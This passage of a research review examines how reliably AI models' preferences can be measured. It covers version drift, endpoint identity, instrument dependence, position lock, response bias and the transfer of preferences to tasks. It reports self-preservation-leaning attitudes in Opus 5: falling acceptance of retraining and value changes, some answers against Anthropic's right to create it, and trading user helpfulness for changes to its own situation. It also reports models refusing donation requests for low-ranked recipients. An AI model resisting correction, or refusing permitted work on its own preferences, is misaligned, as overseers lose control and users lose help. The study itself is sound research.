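Favourite tasks are less stable. Introspection ranked high for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, dropped out of the top 20 for Opus 4.8, and returned for Opus 5, where three of the top 20 tasks concerned introspection or alignment. A researcher who compared only Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 might have reported that interest in introspection had permanently declined.

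Preferences for difficulty changed direction. In the Mythos Preview card, the correlation between a task's difficulty and its rating appeared to grow with a model's capability. But the harder tasks also tended to be more novel and complex, so the models may not have preferred them for their difficulty.

To separate these properties for Opus 4.8, Anthropic rewrote 50 tasks to vary one property at a time, then counted how often the model chose each variant over a fixed set of other tasks. Opus 4.7 leaned towards easier tasks, and Opus 4.8 did so more strongly. In the same kind of test, Mythos 5 clearly preferred the hardest tasks to the easiest, while Opus 5 had no clear preference between them. All the models liked tasks of intermediate difficulty best, so they differed mainly in which level they preferred and how quickly their preference declined as tasks got easier or harder than that.

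Over the full set of tasks, Opus 5's ranking had an agreement of 0.88 with that of Mythos 5 and 0.78 with that of Opus 4.8, the model it upgrades. As a rough comparison, when Anthropic put the question to Mythos Preview in several ways, the resulting ratings correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89, except when it asked which task was the most helpful. The rankings of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 therefore differ about as much as one model's ratings can when the question is reworded.

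### When the order holds but the price moves

Anthropic also asks models to choose between a change to their own circumstances, such as input into their successor's development, and a benefit to users. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 ranked these changes almost identically, with an agreement of 0.94. Both gave priority to receiving information and having a voice in decisions. But Opus 5 chose the change over greater helpfulness more often than the other models did, in 41% of trades compared with 14% to 39%. Only Haiku 4.5 would accept more than trivial harm to people in exchange for a change.

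Anthropic had to rewrite the prompt for this test because Opus 5 reasoned that it would refuse harmful requests anyway, so it could choose the change without making anyone worse off. Anthropic then reran the older models with the new prompt. Readers who compare figures from different cards may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model's preferences. For example, excluding answers that justified the change as good for users lowered Opus 4.8's rate by 4% in its own card and by 10 percentage points in the Opus 5 card.

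Attitudes can also change while Anthropic is training a single version. Anthropic interviewed Opus 5 at regular intervals during post-training and found that most of its views settled early. But the model's acceptance of training and of changes to its values fell from 7.4 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. The share of answers leaning against Anthropic's right to create the model rose from 0% to 18%, then fell to 9% by release. Anthropic does not know why. If it had stopped training earlier, the released model might have given noticeably different answers.

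Comparing versions by their stated attitudes also requires more caution than comparing them by their choices between tasks. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 3* argues that Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as though it had learned in training what to say. If that is right, two versions could have learned different answers and still make the same choices.

### What a model's name identifies

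Anthropic knows which weights it is testing, but outside researchers usually query an endpoint, an internet address where a provider runs a model for many customers, and identify the model by name. They can attribute a difference to a new version only if the name reliably refers to one model.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether sending the same request to the same model name gets the same answer. The study used language models to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. It did not examine preferences, but ranking solutions poses much the same measurement problem as ranking options. Zhu and Zhang set the required reliability in advance, and the judge fell short of it in both main tests.

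In one test, Zhu and Zhang had the model assess four solutions to each problem, then repeated the assessments. The median rank correlation was 0.40, below the required 0.90. The choice of problems explains much of this failure. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so the model had little basis for ranking them and tiny fluctuations could reverse the order.

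The other test used 100 requests to rank ten solutions. Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests at least 24 hours later, and only 78 of the rankings matched exactly, fewer than the 99 they had required. To find out whether the model had changed overnight, they ran the requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so the delay made no real difference. Endpoints from four providers all showed this instability, with median agreement from 74% to 88%.

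One possible cause is that servers process many customers' requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. Zhu and Zhang produced similar instability by putting a heavy load on a server they controlled, but they could not establish that this explains the instability of the commercial endpoints.

This noise affects forced-choice studies less than the figures suggest. A single swap among ten solutions counts as a mismatch, but individual pairs kept the same order 98.6% of the time across the 100 repeated requests. Asking each question 20 times, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would average out much of the remaining noise. The effect is larger in studies that collect a long ranking only once or compare options of nearly equal value.

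Zhu and Zhang propose that every study report how precisely it identified its model, on a ladder with three levels.

| Level | What the researcher can identify | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's name only | How the endpoint behaved during the test |
| L1 | A snapshot fixed by the provider | The weights were the same, though answers may still vary |
| L2 | Known weights on specified hardware, with software designed for repeatable results | Answers are much more repeatable, provided the researcher checks |

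In a test of L2 with one open-weight model, the model's rankings matched 98.7% of the time on a quiet server and 89% of the time on a busy one, excluding malformed replies.

The model behind a name can also change over months, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant. *Silent Updates* (2026) documents that DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has used the name for several models. Of the nine providers in that study, five document snapshots that users can select, and only two publish a central list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months, including in their safety behaviour.

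Endpoints with the same model name can also differ between providers. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers, and 92 of the 96 endpoints it covers matched their labels. One of the four exceptions was labelled Kimi K2.5 but looked like the earlier Kimi K2. The test also flagged 22 endpoints as different from the same model at other providers, although mislabelled endpoints in the comparison may account for some of these.

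*The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a much larger discrepancy. In its tests, gemini-3.1-pro-preview received harmful requests by two routes at the same time. The model complied with 57% of them through the free tier of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, but with only 12% through Google. Even with a dated snapshot specified on OpenRouter, compliance ranged from 57% to 19% over twelve days. A researcher who tested an old version by one route and a new version by the other could mistake a gap like this for a change in the model.

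### When the old version is gone

Once a developer withdraws a model without releasing its weights, outsiders can no longer test it. If a researcher then looks for an old result in the model's successor and does not find it, the preference may have changed, the original result may have been a fluke, or the earlier endpoint may have been serving a model other than the one named. Retesting the original model would help tell these explanations apart, but only the developer could still do it.

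Outside researchers also cannot run better tests on a model once it is retired. Anthropic could rerun earlier versions of Claude when it found a flaw in its welfare prompt. Outsiders can reanalyze a retired model's saved answers, but they cannot learn from them how the model would have answered new questions.

Open-weight models largely avoid this problem because anyone who kept a copy of the weights can run them again. With a closed model, outside researchers have to run the same test on the old and new versions while the developer offers both.

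## How much of a measured preference comes from the test?

In August 2026, Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes using five different tests. About 88% of the variation that distinguished the models' preferences changed with the test. The preferences the models shared were more consistent across tests, but on any single test, more than half of the agreement came from the models reacting to that test in the same way.

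### Fifteen outcomes, five instruments

The outcomes all concern the model's own situation. They include shutdown, deletion of its weights, human oversight, memory across conversations, repetitive work and being able to leave a distressing conversation, which some Claude models can already do. Hung used these instruments:

| Instrument | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Choose between two described states | Fitted utility |
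| Self-prediction | Predict which of two states it is about to choose | Fitted utility |
| Numerical ramp | Collect points while the cost of one option rises in numbered steps | Level at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with the cost described in words | Level at which it stops taking the points |
| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth a unit of another | Logarithm of the rate |

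Five repeats of every combination gave 3,000 possible scores. A higher score always meant greater willingness to accept the outcome. Because the instruments use different units, Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes the rankings comparable, but it removes any difference in the overall strength of the models' preferences.

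The analysis needed a complete set of scores for every model it covered, and 158 scores were missing. Most of these were for Hermes, which gave a usable answer to only 37.1% of requests and often hit the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of requests, and when it stated an exchange rate, the answer was always zero, so its outcomes could not be ranked. Llama was missing only about 5 of its 375 scores but was still excluded because its set was incomplete. The main results therefore cover five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

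The instrument also affected how often the models gave usable answers. They did so 71.9% of the time when asked for an exchange rate, compared with 92.3% for the verbal ramp. The choice of instrument can therefore influence which models end up in the results.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Hung used generalisability theory to find out where the variance came from. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed this theory to assess how reliable tests are. In this theory, a facet is any condition that could have been different, such as the instrument or the repeat. The method estimates how much of the variance comes from each facet and each combination of facets.

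The components that combine factors matter most here. If model A scores +1 for human oversight and model B scores −1, with both forced choice and a ramp, the difference persists across instruments and counts towards the model-by-outcome component. For weight deletion, suppose A scores +1 and B −1 with forced choice, but A scores −1 and B +1 with the ramp. These differences are equally large but cancel out when averaged across instruments, so they count towards the three-way component, which combines model, instrument and outcome.

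| Source | Variance | Share | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | A ranking common to all models and instruments |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | A change of ranking that the models share when the instrument changes |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | Differences between models that persist across instruments |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | Differences between models that change with the instrument |
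| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Variation between repeats of the same measurement |

Only the third and fourth rows distinguish one model from another. Instrument dependence is the fourth row's share of the two:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

Some instrument dependence would appear even if the instruments all measured the same thing, because the estimates are noisy. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured the same set of preferences in each model. Instrument dependence averaged 0.278 in these simulations and never exceeded 0.442. The measured value is well above that, and it stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that were hard to grade by intensity.

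The exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that it is high. Hung did the study alone during a research sprint, sent every request through OpenRouter and collected the answers in 102 minutes. The study covered only five models, and Claude wasn't one of them. One of the five, Gemini, gave an exchange rate of exactly zero 96% of the time, so its rescaled profile on that instrument depends on a few other answers. But leaving out any single instrument, including the exchange-rate one, never brought the figure below 0.813.

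### How well one test predicts another

The generalisability coefficient turns these components into a forecast. It is the share of the variance in a model's distinctive profile that would reappear with a fresh set of instruments and repeats. Using more instruments averages out the three-way component, and using more instruments or more repeats averages out the residual. For five instruments with five repeats each, the coefficient is:

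0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

For one instrument and one repeat, it is:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051

A study of the second kind would reproduce only about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. More repeats would help little. With five instruments, the coefficient could not exceed 0.42 even with unlimited repeats, because the term 0.1963/5 would remain.

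Hung estimates that reaching a coefficient of 0.80, a common standard for decisions about an individual case, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each. This assumes that new instruments are drawn at random from the same pool as the existing ones, some of which nearly duplicate each other. When rankings were averaged across all eight models, forced choice correlated at 0.99 with self-prediction, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp. Adding more variants of forced choice would therefore make the results look more consistent without testing whether they carry over to anything else. A few instruments that depended less on their format could help more than dozens of poor ones.

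The negative correlation may be an error. Hung had to write the favourable half of the verbal ramp, because the original study supplied only unfavourable wording, and acknowledges that the scale could be reversed. This problem doesn't affect the near-zero correlation with the numerical ramp.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows why researchers can miss this kind of unreliability. The tutorial uses simulated data in which language models grade written requests. Repeated runs with the same prompt and model agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.93. But the reliability coefficient for a single run was only 0.74 when the choice of prompt and model was counted as a source of error. Five runs of the same combination raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

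Kishore also explains that the right coefficient depends on the claim. A researcher making claims only about the models in the study can treat them as fixed, so their particular reactions count as signal. The same reasoning applies to instruments. With one instrument and five repeats, Hung's components give a coefficient of 0.77 for a claim about that instrument alone, but 0.10 for a claim about the model's preferences under other instruments. The same data can therefore be reliable evidence of how a model answers forced-choice questions but very weak evidence of what it would do in the points game.

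### The outcomes that held up

An average over 15 outcomes can hide large differences, so Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome. It was highest for human oversight (0.894), followed by criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746). It was 0.000 for weight deletion, memory continuity, exiting a distressing interaction and a reduction in computing power.

The 0.894 for oversight means that the five models differed from one another in much the same way whichever instrument Hung used, not that they welcomed oversight. All five could strongly object to losing their memory, and the coefficient for that would still be zero if they objected equally. Weight deletion had the largest model-by-instrument variance of any outcome, so the models did differ in their answers, but which of them objected most depended on the test.

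The zeros are rounded up from slightly negative estimates, which arise when a component is too small to separate from noise. With only five models, all 15 coefficients are imprecise, so the highest is likely to be somewhat too high. Oversight is a good candidate for a follow-up with more models.

### Why the models still look alike

The five models' average rankings still correlated with one another, from 0.62 (GPT and DeepSeek) to 0.95 (GLM and Kimi), with a mean of 0.77. These correlations are compatible with an instrument dependence of 0.876 because they mostly reflect what the models share, while instrument dependence concerns only the differences between them.

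The components predict almost exactly the correlation that Hung observed. Averaged over five instruments, the shared variance is 0.1883 + 0.3124/5, or 0.251. The variance specific to each model, including noise, is 0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25, or 0.080. The expected correlation is the shared part of the total:

0.251 / (0.251 + 0.080) = 0.76

Some of this agreement is also a product of the instruments. The instrument-by-outcome component represents a reaction that the models have in common, such as all of them rating shutdown lower on a ramp than in a forced choice. With five instruments, it makes up about a quarter of the shared part:

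0.0625 / (0.1883 + 0.0625) = 0.25

With only one instrument, nothing averages it out, and its share rises to 0.3124 / (0.1883 + 0.3124), or 62%.

The same components can also show what happens when researchers compare two rankings, each from one instrument with five repeats. These are the average correlations they imply:

| | Same instrument | Different instruments |
|---|---|---|
| One model, measured twice | 0.92 | 0.27 |
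| Two different models | 0.63 | 0.24 |

On average, two different models given the same test would produce much more similar rankings than one model given two different tests. When the tests differ, two rankings from the same model would agree hardly more than two rankings from different models. Similar tests, such as the ramps, would agree better than this average.

This affects how to read the agreement between different developers' models. Mazeika and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues each relied on a single instrument. If those instruments affected answers the way Hung's did, much of the similarity they found could come from the models handling that kind of question in the same way. The agreement would still be real and repeatable, but it might not extend to other tests. However, they measured different outcomes and traits from Hung's, so the 62% figure does not transfer directly.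 A preference for saving more lives rather than fewer probably depends less on the format than a preference between shutdown and repetitive work does.

### Two models with the same base weights

Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes share base weights and differ only in post-training, so their preference rankings should be similar if preferences come mainly from pretraining. But the correlation between their rankings was 0.05, while the correlation between Llama's and those of DeepSeek, which has unrelated weights, was 0.60. This supports Hung's earlier prediction that preferences would follow post-training.

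The correlation of 0.05 is weak evidence because Hermes gave no usable answer to nearly two-thirds of the requests. Its ranking is the noisiest of the eight, and noise lowers every correlation. Hermes did not correlate above 0.26 with any model, although models with nothing in common but their role as assistants usually agreed well. Hermes may have unusual preferences, or it may have given too few usable answers to reveal them. Even with clean data, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 outcomes would be compatible with a true value from about −0.47 to 0.55. Hung suggests running the pair again with a higher length limit.

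### When the answer follows the letter

Other studies have found specific ways a test's format can produce or hide a preference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, examined a problem with forced choice that they call position lock, in which a model gives the same letter whatever the options are. Such a model looks indifferent when its answers to both orders of the options are counted together.

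Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, such as whether to put consistency before mercy. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 with the two options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time, so it chose each option 50% of the time. Claude Fable 5 usually switched letters when the options switched places, and chose the same option 93% of the time.

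An indifferent model can look locked onto one letter by chance. If it answers each dilemma 20 times in each order, the same letter will be more frequent in both orders for about 34% of dilemmas, or 6 out of 18. DeepSeek V4 Flash looked locked on all 18 dilemmas and Opus 4.8 on 11, both more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 5 looked locked on nine, which could be due to chance. The study reports a correlation of −0.986 between the share of locked dilemmas and an index of how decisive a model seems, but this mostly follows from how the index is calculated, since it scores a locked dilemma as almost perfectly indecisive.

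Retesting the same models gives better evidence. On an index from 0 (every choice at 50%) to 1 (every choice unanimous), Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 0.66 through the API. The number of locked dilemmas fell from 11 to 7, and then to 4 when Won and colleagues also enabled reasoning. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 when it could reason before answering. Much of the apparent neutrality therefore came from how the researchers had accessed the model.

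The route also affected whether Opus would answer. Through the API, it refused 10.3% of the forced choices, often explaining that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. It never refused through Claude Code, and it stopped refusing through the API when given a general instruction of the kind that coding agents use.

Position lock mainly undermines conclusions about how strong a preference is. A locked model ends up near 50%, so lock alone cannot make two models appear to prefer opposite options. Where two models clearly chose opposite options, both must have been responding to the content. Grok 3 disagreed with five other models in this way, and these reversals made up 73% to 88% of the measured distance between Grok 3 and those models. Position lock may also be becoming less common. Claude Opus 5 looked locked on three of the 18 dilemmas in Korean and at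 most one in English, which is fewer than chance alone would produce in an indifferent model.

### Bias on rating scales

Rating scales have a related weakness, which is response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with items whatever they say. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models' answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire with those of 20,993 people. Some items point in opposite directions. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", so agreeing with both suggests a habit of agreeing.

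Comparing answers to the two kinds of item separates the trait from the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second is one point above the midpoint in worry and has no bias. A model that answers 4 to both is at the midpoint in worry and has a bias of one point towards agreement.

Across respondents, a real trait makes the averages for the two kinds of item move in opposite directions, while bias makes them move together. If r is the correlation between those averages, the share of variation between respondents due to bias is (1 + r)/2. For neuroticism, r was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so the share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, it was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item.

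Meyer and colleagues found less bias in the ten proprietary models, but still more than in the average of human respondents, where individual biases largely cancel out. The other 46 models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the overall percentages mostly describe smaller models. The questionnaire was also written for people, and an item such as "I like to go to parties" may not measure anything in a language model.

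For these reasons, the figure of 81% to 90% does not apply directly to preference studies. Presenting both orders in a forced-choice test helps control for response bias, as opposite items do on a questionnaire. The points game that Mikaelson and colleagues used is more vulnerable to this bias because the penalty was always attached to option 3. A model with a fixed tendency to answer "3" would appear indifferent to the penalty.

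Models do seem to differ in ways that response bias cannot explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how emotionally arousing or morally good each word was. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its reactions to particular words. These reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, far more than chance would produce. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from another model's. But the models gave every rating as a number, so the study cannot show whether this consistency would hold in a different kind of test.

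### Ratings, choices and free answers

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that. They gave 35 configurations of open-weight models the same 5,144 situations in several formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs in both orders, and wrote their own answers without seeing any options.

Ratings did predict choices. Only 17 of the 35 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare the two, partly because 15 of those 35 were base models, which often ignored the required format. In a typical configuration of these 17, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. All 17 did better than chance in each of the four sets of situations, and 10 passed the researchers' full set of statistical checks.

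Chetvergov and colleagues also worked out which of ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, each model favoured in each format. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The last two are less certain because another model had to identify the values in the free text, and it did not label enough answers in any configuration to meet the study's standard.

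In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own answer to the same situation, it focused on safety, legal options and regaining control.

The order of the options had a detectable effect in all 18 configurations that met the requirements for testing it, but the effect was usually small. At most, a model chose the first option about 16 percentage points more often than it would in an even split. The most robust result across formats was that models preferred their own earlier answers to alternatives the researchers supplied. This held in all 17 qualifying configurations, even where the values in the two formats had come to differ. It could reflect a preference for familiar wording as much as for what the answers recommend.

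These correlations are higher than the 0.27 that Hung's components imply for one model under two instruments, partly because rating two responses and choosing between them are similar tasks, and averages over thousands of situations contain little noise. The correlations also include any ranking of values that all the models share, so a model could score 0.73 without having any preference that distinguishes it from the others. *STONIC* therefore doesn't contradict Hung's finding about the differences between models.

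Even the set of permitted answers can change the result. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favoured in concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, the rank correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation was about 0.7, counting only the abstract questions where it picked a side. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell close to zero or below for many models, because they took a side so rarely that there was little left to rank.

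Prices can be even less stable. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), a Claude Haiku model and GPT-4o mini named the highest yearly tax they would accept in nine scenarios. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. When asked instead to vote yes or no on a $3,000 tax, Haiku voted yes every time and GPT-4o mini 87% of the time, even though the vote assumed a lower income. An exchange rate based on either format would have badly mispredicted the answers in the other.

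### What coherence can establish

Defenders of preference research can reply that some formats give very coherent results, as Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice test did for GPT-4o. Buchanan and Foster found that every model they tested favoured a plainly better portfolio, and that the models rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Rewording a question often makes little difference. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), large models were fairly consistent across 8,000 questions that included paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

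The utilities predict new choices between different outcomes, which is good evidence that the models' choices are not random. A model that answered at random, or always gave the same letter, could not produce such utilities. The preferences also tend to match common sense, which would be unlikely if the models were ignoring the content. Within the test's format, researchers can treat the utilities as a useful description of what a model will choose.

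Coherent choices do not show that a description of a model's preferences applies outside the test format. A model that always chose the longer of two descriptions would rank the options without cycles, and its choices would stay the same when their order was reversed. Buchanan and Foster similarly distinguish coherence about the content of a choice from indifference to irrelevant features, and the models did much better on coherence. In Kishore's simulation, all the graders gave extra credit for length, and this shared bias made their scores look more reliable.

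Meyer and colleagues found the same thing in real models. On questionnaires whose items nearly all pointed the same way, the models' answers had an internal consistency of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a single underlying trait. The consistency disappeared on questionnaires that balanced items pointing in opposite directions. High consistency is therefore more convincing when the test would have exposed the likely biases.

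When instruments disagree, some of them may still be good. Forced choice might measure a model's preferences well while the ramps measure how literally it follows an instruction to collect points. In that case, averaging the two would make the measurement worse. We can't tell from Hung's data which instrument is better, because they contain only answers to tests. One way to find out is to check which instrument best predicts what a model does on a real task.

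## Does a preference found in a test carry over to the model's work?

A preference measured in a test predicts a model's recommendations much better than the quality of its work. In one study of five models, each model's measured preferences matched the advice it gave and the requests for advice it refused. These preferences had little or no effect on the accuracy of the models' answers, and a separate study found no detectable effect on the quality of models' writing. Even a choice between the same two options can change with the deployment context, especially when neither is obviously better.

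### Putting the question inside a task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same choices in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script and a neutral context with no task. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

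Each prompt began with a line naming the context, followed by the question, its two options, and an instruction to reason within that context before answering. The model could write up to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) before choosing A or B. Researchers already knew that giving a model a different identity could change its answers, and none of the prompts did this. The vlog prompt came closest, because the model had to write in the first person as the user.

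One experiment covered 15 countries and six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. In each context, the models compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order. Trhlik and colleagues then compared the contexts two at a time, testing whether each model's choices on each trait differed.

The models' choices shifted by a statistically significant amount in 111 of these 300 comparisons (37%). Chance alone would produce about 15 such shifts. For Llama 3.3 70B, context shifted choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%, both consistent with chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, with shifts in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

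### From one model to all of generative AI

This experiment re-tested findings from a much larger audit of a single model. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham put 20.3 million questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini between March and May 2025. For each question, the model had to choose between two places, for example by saying whether Germany or Brazil was safer. Across 311 types of comparison, they found a systematic bias towards the Global North, meaning the world's richer and mostly Western countries. When they asked where people were smarter, every high-income country came in the top group and most African countries in the bottom one.

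Kerche and colleagues concluded that bias is "an intrinsic feature of generative AI". The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) presented the finding as one about ChatGPT as a whole. Both claims go beyond GPT-4o mini, the model in the audit. Kerche and colleagues describe only one check against another model in detail, and it used a single question about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, gave a different answer from GPT-4o mini 3% of the time.

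Kerche and colleagues support the wider claim mainly with theory. Language models learn from text that describes rich, English-speaking places in far more detail than others, so models trained on similar text should inherit a similar bias. But the researchers acknowledge in a note that models from Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, would have different biases.

Trhlik and colleagues found that Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the Global South on the subjective traits. These models come from France, China and the United States, so the direction of the bias does not simply follow the developer's country. Compared with their own averages, all five models shifted towards the Global North in the neutral context and towards the Global South when writing a vlog. An audit that asks questions without added context, as the original audit did, would therefore measure these models near the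 northern end of their range.

The re-test did not include GPT-4o mini, so it does not overturn the result for that model. It also covered only four subjective traits. GPT-4o mini itself ranked Costa Rica first for vibes and placed Brazil and Nigeria high for music, so some of the difference between the two studies may come from the choice of traits. Even so, the re-test shows that a bias found in one model need not point the same way in others.

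### A stable order with unstable prices

Trhlik and colleagues also adapted Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice experiment, using 50 outcomes instead of 500. These included deaths averted in different regions, sums of money, animals saved, nuclear war and the shutdown of an AI system.

The broad ranking held across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, and the average outcome moved only about 2.5 places. But on average, 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. World events such as nuclear war were the most stable, with significant changes in 7% of comparisons, versus 24% for human lives and 34% for animals.

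Exchange rates were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose that in one context, averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, while in another, averting a death has a utility of 2.4 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 2. The order is the same, but the exchange rate falls from 2 to 1.2. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The value of a human life relative to $1 million or $100 million varied by a factor of 1.89.

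The factor of 2.47 compares the two most extreme contexts for each pair of outcomes. Between two typical contexts, the rate changed by a factor of 1.55. Some of this variation would appear even if context had no effect, because each utility is an estimate. A ratio can also change sharply when the utility in the denominator is near zero, which may be why the factor was above 38 for the most variable 5% of pairs.

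Some of the shifts affected choices that matter for safety. In the school-essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other three contexts, including the neutral one, so a researcher who used only the neutral context would have missed this.

Claude was again the model most sensitive to context, which significantly changed 33% of its rankings, compared with 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages probably exaggerate the difference in sensitivity, because the average outcome moved about as far in both models (2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama). Claude's shifts may have been easier to detect because its answers were less noisy. The exchange rates are better evidence that Claude is more sensitive. The median factor was 3.68 for Claude and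 1.69 for Llama, even though noise would tend to raise Llama's figure more.

Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants to say. Someone studying what a model values would need to know which, but for someone using the model to write news articles, the effect on its choice is the same either way.

The models in this experiment also chose between two options rather than writing the finished article. In a smaller exploration, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write freely on 100 topics and scored the texts for emotion and personality. The models' ranking on each trait changed with the context, but they typically differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

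### General principles and particular cases

A model can also endorse a principle in general but depart from it in a particular case. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their revealed preferences, which are the ones their choices imply. They wrote 23 general questions and matched each with several concrete scenarios. For each question, they measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices in the scenarios followed it.

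The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a difference of that size, a model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time might follow it in just over half of the scenarios. The averages are similar, but the models were inconsistent about different things. On reciprocal behaviour, such as returning favours, the difference was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini. On moral dilemmas, it was 0.241 for GPT-4.1 and 0.423 for Gemini.

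Some of these gaps may come from questions that do not quite match. In one case, GPT-4.1 said that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. When it then played a man called Peter, it chose the more attractive woman over the richer one, but as a woman called Kate, it chose the richer man. The first question was about people in general, so the model could answer it accurately and still choose differently as Kate. The contrast between Peter and Kate is more convincing evidence that gender affected the choice, because the two characters had the same looks and income. GPT-4.1 explained Kate's choice in terms of compatibility and did not mention gender.

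The comparison covers only two models. Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but left it out because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions. Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers to abstract questions about values. They found that stated and revealed rankings agreed better in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions did not reliably improve the agreement, and consistently worsened it in Claude models.

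### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether preferences measured in one conversation predict what a model does in another. They used five frontier models from two developers, which they do not name, and 72 possible donation recipients. The models compared the recipients in pairs and, separately, ranked 36 of them in a single list. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

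In new conversations, a simulated user said they had won $1,000 and asked which of two recipients to give it to. All five models gave advice that very closely matched their measured preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

This test is easy to pass. Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking models which recipient had the most positive impact on the world, and advising someone who wants to give money away requires nearly the same judgement. The result does show that the judgement carries over to a user who never asked about the model's preferences.

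Slama and colleagues found a more surprising pattern when they repeated the donation question without the wording that discouraged refusals and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when they had ranked the recipients low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

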